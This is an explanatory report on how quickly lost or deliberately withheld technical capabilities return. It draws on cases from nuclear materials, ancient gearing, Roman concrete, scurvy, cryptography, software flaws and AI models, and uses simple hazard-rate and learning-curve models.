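# How quickly lost or suppressed technical capabilities are rediscovered or reconstructed

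## What does it mean for a capability to be lost, suppressed or reconstructed?

A technical capability is the ability of a group or system to produce a given technical result reliably. Capabilities sometimes disappear, through neglect or by design, and many later return. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, describes how in the 2000s the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads could no longer make Fogbank, a warhead material it had produced in the 1980s, and needed years to recover the process. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, an AI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish how it had built the model, but by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 with a model that anyone could download.

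If a capability comes back after being banned, hidden or deleted, its return was only delayed, and it is hard to judge whether the delay was worth what was given up for it without knowing how long it lasted. Three months may be enough to patch some vulnerable software, but it is not enough to negotiate a treaty.

A lost capability is one that someone could once exercise but nobody currently can. A suppressed capability is one that somebody has deliberately withheld, banned, deleted or removed from an AI model, though the means to recreate it may survive. OpenAI could always use its own method, so that method was suppressed, not lost. Reconstruction is the return of a capability by any route, and the reconstruction lag is the time it takes. People can disagree about what was lost. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) denied GAO's finding that it had lost the knowledge of how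 to make the warhead material Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the reply, in which the agency said it had kept the recipe but lost the factory and many of the experienced staff. Either way, it could not make Fogbank, but replacing a missing recipe requires different work from replacing a missing factory.

### Where a capability is stored

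A capability is held in some mix of documents, people, equipment with its supply chains, and trained artefacts, which matter mostly in AI. The effect of a loss or a ban depends on which of these it reaches.

Documents hold explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. People also hold tacit knowledge, a skill learned by practice that documents do not fully capture. Destroying the documents does little damage if the skilled people remain, at least until they retire. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in 1968. Anybody who had already built the simple version of the laser could build another in a few days.

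Losing the people but keeping the documents is much worse. Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he traced the failures to a detail of layout that a circuit diagram did not show. Written instructions could also make parts seem to need more precision than they did. One British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it could not make a set of parts to the precision it thought necessary. An American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and they worked.

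Two other sociologists, Mackenzie and Spinardi, extend this argument to nuclear weapons in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They argue that textbook physics will survive, but practical design skill will be lost when the people who have it die, and their successors would have to go through a learning process much like the original invention. Their best evidence is that Soviet designers, who received a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945 and set out to copy it, took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. However, the Soviet Union had been devastated by the war and also had to produce the plutonium, so the four years reflect missing equipment as well as missing skill, which weakens the evidence. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

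Lost equipment has to be rebuilt or bought again, which money can usually speed up. Money is seldom enough, though, because skilled staff stop practising and drift away when a plant stops, and new equipment requires new skills. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Iraq bought key machinery but still needed time to learn to run it. Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb* that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of documents for their enrichment programme, but still lost equipment and probably weeks of work to a fault that they could diagnose only by trial and error.

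A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what output it gives for any input. Developers set these numbers through training, which means running the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it is very expensive for leading models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, according to the NTIA, a US government agency that studied the release of weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas users can access a closed model only through its developer.

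Deleting a model's weights destroys an expensive product but leaves nearly everything that went into making it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. A developer that deleted its model would have to pay to train it again, but would not have to reinvent the method. Deletion also eliminates the model only if no other copy exists. As the NTIA points out, people who have downloaded a model can pass it on by other means, and the developer cannot recall it.

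### Four routes back

The stores that survive determine how a capability can return. If none survive, people can only rediscover it blindly, without knowing that anyone has succeeded before them. Collins's laser came close to this. The Canadian laboratory's work stayed classified for two years, yet a British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version at most six months after the Canadian one did. On Collins's dates, that was before the public announcement. An allied defence laboratory may have heard something, so "blind" is perhaps too strong. Oddly, neither the British nor the French laboratory seems to have thought of the simpler design.

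An existence proof is public knowledge that something can be done, without knowledge of how. Before the Canadians got their laser to run, other people had told them, on paper and in conversation, that the idea was hopeless. Most British physicists in the field learned that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. People who try to replicate a capability from an existence proof still have to find a method, but they already know that one exists.

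Replicating a capability from a description should be quicker, but the description often leaves out more than it appears to. The first formal article on the laser appeared in June 1970, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that such articles always prove that their authors have done the work but never enable anyone else to do it. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' published measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

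The remaining route is recovery from a residue, a surviving piece of the capability itself, such as a mothballed pilot plant, a retired engineer or a forgotten backup of a model's weights. Developers sometimes try to change a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge, which is called unlearning. If traces remain in the weights, further training may bring the knowledge back, which is called relearning. Distillation is similar to recovery from a residue because it trains one model on samples of another's output.

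Most cases combine these routes. The British laboratories read about the laser, then telephoned, visited and hired people from places that had a working one.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Measuring a lag requires choosing a start and an end, and usually more than one choice of each is defensible. The laser first ran in early 1968, and the public learned of it in January 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. That is a lag of about three and a half years from the first operation, or eighteen months from the announcement. For the two laboratories that were close behind on the advanced version, the lag was six months or less. The longest of these figures, all for one device, is about seven times the shortest.

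The recovery time for a lost capability can start at the loss or at the first attempt to recover it. Decades may pass between the two, and a recovery time that includes them reflects demand for the capability more than the difficulty of recovering it.

The choice of when to stop the clock matters just as much. The earliest option is the first success, but that can be a poor guide to reliable production. One of Collins's respondents reported that big lasers of this type would work perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. Wide access comes later still, and in this case the first commercial models reached the market some months after Collins's survey. The clock should stop at the first success if a single success anywhere would do the harm, but wide access is the better choice if the harm needs many users, and it will make the lag look longer.

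### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

When a leader and a follower are both moving, as AI developers are, there is a further ambiguity. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the point where the leader stands now. Suppose the leader is d points ahead on some scale and improves by a points a year, while the follower improves by b points a year. If both rates hold steady, then

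backward-looking gap = d / a

forward-looking gap = d / b

The two gaps are equal only when both sides improve at the same speed. If the leader is improving faster, the backward-looking gap is shorter, and quoting it makes the follower look closer than it is.

In July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi-K3, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Chinese models lagged behind the American frontier in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The frontier is the best performance that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. On an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, Kimi-K3 matched the American frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Projecting the trend for Chinese models forward gave a longer lag. The American company Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and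 the trend would reach that model's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with an uncertainty range of about nine to fourteen months.

Even these numbers depend on the choice of start date and index. The eleven months become more than twelve if the count starts in late February, when Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview, and fewer than eight if it starts on the day Kimi-K3 was announced. The backward-looking gap shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.6 months on a different index, weighted towards everyday usefulness.

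For suppression, the forward-looking question is normally the right one, because a developer deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know when someone else will match it, but the answer is a forecast. In July 2026, observers could tell only that no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview on this index after a little over three months. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation stopped before the capability returned, so only a minimum lag is known. Leaving out censored cases would make the average lag look too short.

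### Hazard rates and half-lives

Some suppressed capabilities return in months and others not for decades, so a single typical lag is not much use. A hazard rate does better. It is the chance per unit of time that a capability not yet reconstructed is reconstructed, usually written h. If h stays constant, the share of comparable capabilities still suppressed after time t is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

For one capability, S(t) is the probability that it is still away. The half-life, the time by which half of them should have returned, follows from setting S(t) to one half:

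half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

With a hazard of 0.5 per year the half-life is about 1.4 years. Some 61% of the capabilities are still suppressed after one year and 8% after five. (The chance of return within the first year is 39% and not 50%, because the hazard applies at each moment only to those that have not come back yet.)

Usually several groups are looking. A capability stays suppressed only while every one of them fails, so if they work independently their chances of failure multiply, and multiplying exponentials means adding the rates:

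h = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Five independent groups, each with a half-life of ten years on its own, have a joint half-life of two years. Secrecy is therefore less likely to last in a crowded field, and stopping one of the five groups gains little because it raises the joint half-life only to two and a half years.

The assumption of independence is doubtful in practice. If all five groups are waiting for the same scarce chips, they will fail together, and adding their rates overstates the combined hazard. A constant hazard is also doubtful. Some capabilities depend on a factory that takes time to rebuild, so their hazard begins near zero and climbs. In AI, the hazard should also climb because more groups can make the attempt as the computing power it requires falls. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023,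 according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. For example, a constant hazard of 0.1 per year gives a half-life of almost seven years. If the hazard starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, half of the capabilities are back in about two and a half years.

The hazard also depends on whether anyone is trying to recover the technique. If nobody is, the hazard is close to zero, however easy recovery would be.

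## How long do techniques stay lost once people stop using them?

The time between losing a technique and recovering it consists of idle time, before anyone tries to recover it, and working time, while they try. Two recent cases from the American nuclear weapons programme are well dated because auditors followed them. Three older cases have much longer gaps and much vaguer dates.

### Fogbank

The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank, a material used in the W76 submarine warhead, around 1990 and later dismantled the production building. Nobody needed more until 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish the W76. The Government Accountability Office found that by then almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, NNSA had few records of the process, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

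NNSA judged that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007. The factory, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA had meant to practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, but ran out of money for this in 2003 and did less work there than planned. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort across the laboratories and plants failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

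GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for developing a substitute material, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. The total excludes the cost of the new factory.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs warheads, published its own account in 2009, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to the summary in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new factory's material was purer than the original. The warhead needed the old level of impurity, so staff had to revise the process to restore it. Evidently the people who wrote the records had not known that the impurity mattered, or had not thought to mention it. NNSA recertified the process in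 2008. It judged success by whether the material met its design requirements, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Some critics deny that the Fogbank case involved lost skill. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) used GAO's audit to argue that NNSA had managed the programme terribly and that commentators were mistaking poor planning for an erosion of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that Fogbank had only needed some priority. Both groups had a stake in the answer, since advocates of new warheads were citing the loss of skill as a reason to build them.

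The dates support the critics on the delay, since the factory opened about a year late and the warhead was also about a year late. Successful production came in the spring of 2008, roughly two years after the factory opened around March 2006, and NNSA had originally allowed two years for relearning. But an organisation that still had the skill would not have needed those two years. In 2000 NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

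In November 2026 NNSA approved Y-12 to resume production of binary alloy, which, like Fogbank, is a warhead material. The United States had been unable to make it for 20 years. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) describes how the country relied on a limited stock in the meantime. It does not give a date for the start of the recovery effort, so the recovery work took at most 20 years.

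### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a thermonuclear weapon. During the Cold War the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015). Production ended in 1989, the year the FBI raided the plant, which had broken environmental law.

The first attempt at recovery began seven years later, in 1996, when the government gave Los Alamos National Laboratory the job of recreating the pit for a single submarine warhead, the W88. Inspectors have to destroy a pit now and then to check the condition of the stockpile, and Rocky Flats had not made enough spares for the W88. Los Alamos had the only complete plutonium manufacturing capability left in the country. It built nine development pits between 1998 and 2002 and the first pit made by an approved process in 2003. In June 2007 it completed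 one that inspectors accepted for the stockpile. Because the United States no longer tested weapons underground, the laboratory had to show by other means that its pit was equivalent to one from Rocky Flats.

Eleven years of work produced the first accepted pit but did not restore the old capability. Los Alamos made 29 W88 pits between 2007 and 2011, or about six a year, and then stopped. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, describe a 2011 safety incident that led to a years-long shutdown at the laboratory's plutonium facility.

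The second recovery was for a different warhead, the W87-1. Staff had built more than 40 development pits by mid-2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos Pit-Production Status and Plans* (2023). NNSA accepted the first fully qualified pit on 1 October 2024, after what it called more than eight years of collaboration between its sites (NNSA, 2024).

Large-scale production is still some way off. The law requires a capacity of at least 80 pits a year by 2030, but officials admitted in 2022 that they would miss that deadline. Interim minimums also applied, starting with ten pits in fiscal 2024. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met them, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. In April 2026 the Energy Secretary told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). An NNSA memo from that February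 had set a target of 60 pits a year there by the end of 2028.

A second factory, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is to supply at least 50 pits a year. It is expected to be completed in September 2035 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). The latest official cost is $23.5 billion for the main building alone (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*), and GAO noted in April 2026 that NNSA still had no acceptable estimate for the whole effort. The reconstruction lag was 18 years, measured from the end of production to the first accepted pit. After 37 years NNSA has still not reached 80 pits a year, so the lag to that production rate is censored.

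All this happened even though the pit programme had much better records than the Fogbank programme. Workers at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail, and engineers still use those documents, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Some former workers were also available. Bartman (2021), in *Knowledge transfer*, interviewed five Rocky Flats veterans whom Los Alamos had employed, including a metallurgist who had managed plutonium metalworking at Rocky Flats and had come out of retirement to teach younger staff.

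Recovery may have been slow because of buildings, equipment and safety rules, or because nobody was in a great hurry. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most pits would last at least 100 years, and Spaulding and Asplund put the age of those now in the stockpile at roughly 37 to 48 years. Even the time spent working on recovery depends partly on budgets and urgency, so a country that urgently needed pits might have recovered faster. This limits how far the case supports the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

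### Geared astronomical mechanisms

In 1901, divers recovered the remains of a bronze device from a Roman-era shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. Its gears, 30 of which survive, modelled the movements of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth et al., 2006) dates the device to around the end of the second century BC and describes it as more complex than any known device from the following thousand years.

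Nobody knows why the craft declined. It probably served a few rich patrons and depended on a few workshops, so a break of one generation could have ended it, but no document describes such a break. Some of the skill survived. *Gears from the Byzantines* (Field and Wright, 1985) describes a portable sundial with a simple geared calendar from the late fifth or early sixth century AD, and the scholar al-Biruni wrote about a similar mechanism around 1000.

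Machinery of comparable complexity reappeared in fourteenth-century Europe, with the first great astronomical clocks. Giovanni de' Dondi, a physician and astronomer in Padua, spent 16 years building a clock that showed the motions of the Sun, Moon and five planets, and finished it in 1364. He drew on Ptolemy's astronomy, which scholars had preserved in books, and on the recently invented mechanical clock. He had no Greek device to copy and was not trying to recover a Greek technique. He could test his clock by checking its dials against the astronomical tables.

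The apparent gap of about 1,400 years is an upper limit. People melted down old bronze for reuse, and the Antikythera device survived only because it sank. If better devices existed in, say, the third century AD, they may have left no trace.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that hardened under seawater, and some of their harbour works are still standing. Large-scale use faded with the western empire in the fifth century, when no state was left to commission big harbours. The knowledge survived in part. The architect Vitruvius had described the materials in the first century BC, copyists preserved his book, and Italian builders never entirely stopped using volcanic ash.

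Builders in Britain had no good equivalent of Roman underwater mortar for some 1,300 years, until the engineer John Smeaton needed one to rebuild the Eddystone lighthouse, on a rock that the sea covers at high tide. He took on the job in 1756, tested limes from different places, and found that limestone containing clay gave a lime that would set under water. He combined a lime of this kind with volcanic ash imported from Italy. He judged the mortar by whether it held in the sea, and it did. The lighthouse was lit in 1759, less than four years after he started.

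Matching the exact Roman material is a harder goal. Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, studied mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. It contained small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had often blamed on careless mixing. The team argued that the builders had added quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime, directly to the mix, which heated it strongly and left the lumps behind. Water entering a crack could then dissolve lime from the lumps and redeposit it, closing the crack. When the team made modern samples this way, cracked them and ran water through them, the cracks sealed within weeks, while samples without quicklime kept leaking.

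Vitruvius, however, described mixing lime with water first, so builders who followed his text would have used a different process. Better evidence for the hot method came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 interrupted a building project. Vaserman and colleagues (2025), in *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology*, found piles of quicklime and volcanic ash that workers had already mixed dry. Some builders therefore used the hot method, though perhaps not all did, and not necessarily in harbours.

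Nobody can yet confirm that the modern version will last two thousand years. The Roman standard also overstates how long Roman structures typically lasted, because only the surviving ones can be studied.

### The cure for scurvy

Scurvy kills people who go for months without fresh food. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of his flagship, who stayed fairly healthy while the crews of his other three ships fell ill. The practice did not become common. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments on twelve sick sailors, and the two men who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. He published the result in 1753, but the British navy did not regularly issue lemon juice until 1795. After that, scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

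Nobody knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy. The usual explanation was its acidity, which implied that limes should work as well as lemons, and limes grew in Britain's own colonies in the West Indies. The Royal Navy switched to lime juice in the 1860s. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and the navy's methods of processing and storing it destroyed much of that. But steamships had by then shortened voyages, so few sailors went without fresh food long enough to reveal that the remedy no longer worked.

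The failure became obvious in 1875–76, when scurvy struck a naval expedition to the Arctic that carried lime juice. Instead of going back to lemons, many doctors concluded that citrus juice had never been the real cure, and some came to blame poisons in badly preserved meat. According to Carpenter (1986) in *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C*, the problem was solved partly by luck. The Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, who were studying another disease, beriberi, reported in 1907 that guinea pigs on a grain diet developed scurvy. Most animals make their own vitamin C and would have stayed healthy. Researchers could now test foods quickly, and in 1918 a group in London showed that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice. Chemists identified the vitamin in 1932.

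In this case, the loss went unnoticed for about ten years. People then worked on the problem for three or four decades under the mistaken theory that tainted meat caused scurvy. The remedy was on sale throughout, and Lind's treatise was still in libraries, but readers who accepted that theory had no reason to trust the treatise.

### Idle time and working time

The table lists the two periods separately. The figures for the older cases are rough, and the entry for gears counts de' Dondi's clock as the return of a comparable capability.

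| Case | Idle time | Working time | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | about 10 years | 8 years | Recertified process |
| Plutonium pits, first accepted | 7 years | 11 years | Equivalence to Rocky Flats pits |
| Complex astronomical gearing | up to 1,400 years | 16 years | Agreement with astronomical tables |
| Mortar that sets under water (Britain) | about 1,300 years | under 4 years | Survival in the sea |
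| Scurvy prevention | about 10 years, unnoticed | 31 years to an animal test, 42 to explain the failure of limes | Prevention in guinea pigs |

Working time makes up around half of the total gap for the two weapons cases, about 1% for gears and less than 0.5% for mortar. The centuries-long gaps are therefore a poor measure of how hard the techniques were to recover. They lasted so long because there were no customers, or because nobody knew there was something to recover. Working times range from about three years to about forty, while the total gaps range from under twenty years to 1,400.

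Five cases are too few for an average, and they leave out every technique that nobody has recovered. Later workers also had advantages the original inventors lacked, such as de' Dondi's clockwork. A technique left idle for longer may even take less time to recover once work begins, if general technology has improved in the meantime.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have measured what happens at the start of an idle period, or when production merely slows down. Their starting point is the learning curve: the more units a factory has made, the less labour each new one takes. If organisations also forget, recent production should count for more than old production. A simple model treats experience as a stock K that shrinks a little each month and grows with output q:

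Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ equals 1, nothing is forgotten. Labour per unit then falls as experience, K, rises, typically in proportion to K^(−b). In a common version of the curve, each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20%, which makes b about 0.32.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) applied this approach to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. The yards suited this because many of them built the same standard design at the same time. The authors estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, so a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its experience after a year.

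*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-examined the same programme and estimated smaller losses, of roughly 4% to 6% a month. The yards kept building, so researchers have to infer forgetting from how well recent output predicts productivity, compared with total output. Anything else that changed over time, such as the mix of ships, the equipment or the quality of new recruits, can look like forgetting.

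Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between about 1970 and 1984. Output dropped sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that about 4% of experience disappeared each month, leaving 61% after a year. Lockheed also introduced a new version, which might have raised labour needs by itself, but Benkard allowed for this by letting experience carry over only partly between versions.

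The dispute matters a great deal for short pauses. If experience is lost at 4% a month, half of it is gone in about 17 months, and a factory that restarts after a year needs about 17% more labour per unit than before it stopped, assuming the common learning curve. At 25% a month, half is gone in under two and a half months, and the factory needs about three times as much labour per unit.

The dispute over the rate of loss hardly matters for long gaps. Even if only 4% of the remaining experience is lost each month, less than 1% of the original is left after ten years, so another century of disuse can destroy almost nothing more. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since both studies measured the efficiency of working factories, not the ability to make a thing at all. Documents also last much longer than practice. Still, it would explain why the working time needed to recover a technique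 does not grow in proportion to the time it was out of use.

A short interruption may set a technique back nearly as much as a long one, and the second lapse in plutonium pit production is consistent with that. Los Alamos had spent eleven years learning to make an acceptable pit, and it stopped making them in 2011. Roughly five years later it was developing the process for another warhead, and it then needed about eight more years to make an acceptable pit, although it spent part of that time qualifying a different design.

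## How long does a secret discovery stay with one holder?

The holder of a secret discovery usually has rivals who are already working on the same problem, and stays ahead only until one of them solves it, steals the answer or works it out from a product on sale. A forgotten technique, by contrast, can stay lost for centuries because nobody is looking for it.

### Independent discovery in the open

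In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In a typical case, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Most of the time, the independent discoveries came within the same decade as each other, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

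The sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) reported on 264 cases in which people had made the same discovery independently, all of which he and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined closely. He thought a discovery became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools existed and enough people turned to the problem. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. If so, keeping a technology secret would gain its holder very little.

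But a list of coincidences leaves out everything that only one person discovered, so it cannot show how common coincidences are. Merton himself pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams working on a problem, its solution might no longer be inevitable.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathered studies that estimate the share of discoveries made independently more than once. One study examined 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers also used. Of these, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks this probably overestimates independent discovery, since the same author could have written both papers.

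Structural biology, which works out the shapes of proteins, has better records. Researchers deposit their finished models in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish, so an outsider can see when two teams were unknowingly doing the same work. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

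Estimates from patent data are much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office had to decide who came first when two applicants claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications. That rate is probably too low because it excludes overlaps that never reached a formal decision. Clancy also looked at how often an existing patent blocks a later application, and estimated that up to 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the blocked applicants may have been copying, and other people may have dropped an idea after finding the patent.

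An annual chance p of rediscovery converts into a half-life as follows:

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

If each project takes a year, a 2% to 3% chance of rediscovery per project gives a half-life of 23 to 34 years. By Clancy's calculation, an idea that its discoverer abandoned would then have a 54% to 67% chance of still being undiscovered after 20 years. If each project takes two years, the 2% to 3% chance is spread over twice the time, and the chance that the idea is still undiscovered rises to between 74% and 82%.

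### Why famous discoveries are different

These rates are for ordinary ideas, most of which attract little competition. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. A list of famous discoveries is therefore a list of the problems that the most people worked on, and it overstates the rate of rediscovery for everything else. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% annual chance of rediscovery, which would give a half-life of 6.6 years, but he offers the 10% as an illustration and did not measure it.

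Brian Potter tried to count important inventions more systematically in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had pursued the same idea. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one effort had succeeded or come close. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began developing only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Independence is hard to establish so long afterwards, and Potter admits that he probably got some cases wrong.

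Even so, 38% is far above the rates for ordinary papers and far below "almost all". People who keep a discovery secret presumably think it is valuable. If their rivals can see its value too, the rates for important ideas are the better guide. If the value is apparent only after the discovery, few people will be looking for it, and the secret could last for decades.

People stop looking for a result once somebody publishes it, so none of these studies can show how long others would have taken to find it. Wars and political divisions come closer to a test, since they cut off scientists who would otherwise have read each other's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. The Cold War separation lasted much longer. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had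 been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy takes these cases as confirmation that a discovery can be within reach for a long time without anybody making it.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Cryptography offers a more direct test, because government agencies made discoveries and hid them while university researchers worked on the same subject in public.

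In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. This is now called public-key cryptography, and much of the internet's security depends on it. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in January 1974. Ellis told the story in *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987 and GCHQ released in 1997.

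American researchers who knew nothing of this work reached the same results. Ralph Merkle, then a student, began developing the idea in 1974. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it, along with a method much like Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks.

The reconstruction lag, counted from the British discovery to the open one, was almost seven years for the published idea, a little under three for Williamson's method and about three and a half for Cocks's. GCHQ kept its role secret until December 1997. For the last two decades, anyone could read about the technique in a library, so the secrecy protected only the fact that the British had been first.

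The other secret, a powerful general way of attacking ciphers now known as differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for its unclassified data, and they strengthened the design against it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of the technique, and IBM kept it secret after discussions with the agency. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed the earlier discovery in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

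The lag was 16 years from IBM's discovery and longer from the NSA's, whose date is not public. The cipher was public throughout, so outsiders could examine a design that IBM had built to resist the attack, but for about 15 years none of them published the reason for the design.

Demand may partly explain why one secret lasted three to seven years and the other sixteen. The spread of computer networks gave people outside government an obvious reason to want public-key cryptography, whereas few academics worked on attacking ciphers until the 1980s. With only two cases, though, the difference could easily be due to luck.

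The sample is also biased in both directions. The public knows about these secrets because outsiders caught up and the holders later admitted to having been first. Secrets that nobody has matched may still be secret, and leaving them out makes the typical lag look too short. A second discoverer may also keep quiet, so the time until someone else makes the discovery can be much shorter than the time until someone publishes it. IBM rediscovered something the NSA already knew, and for years nobody outside could tell.

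### Unpublished software flaws

Software flaws are numerous enough to study statistically. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. A government that finds one can report it so that the maker can repair it, or keep it for spying. Keeping it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed if someone else finds it, so the decision depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery.

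Two large studies published in 2017 gave quite different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private group that had found or acquired them over 14 years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year, a half-life of about 12 years.

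*Taking Stock*, a paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android phone system. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. At that rate, half of all flaws would have a second discoverer after about three to four years.

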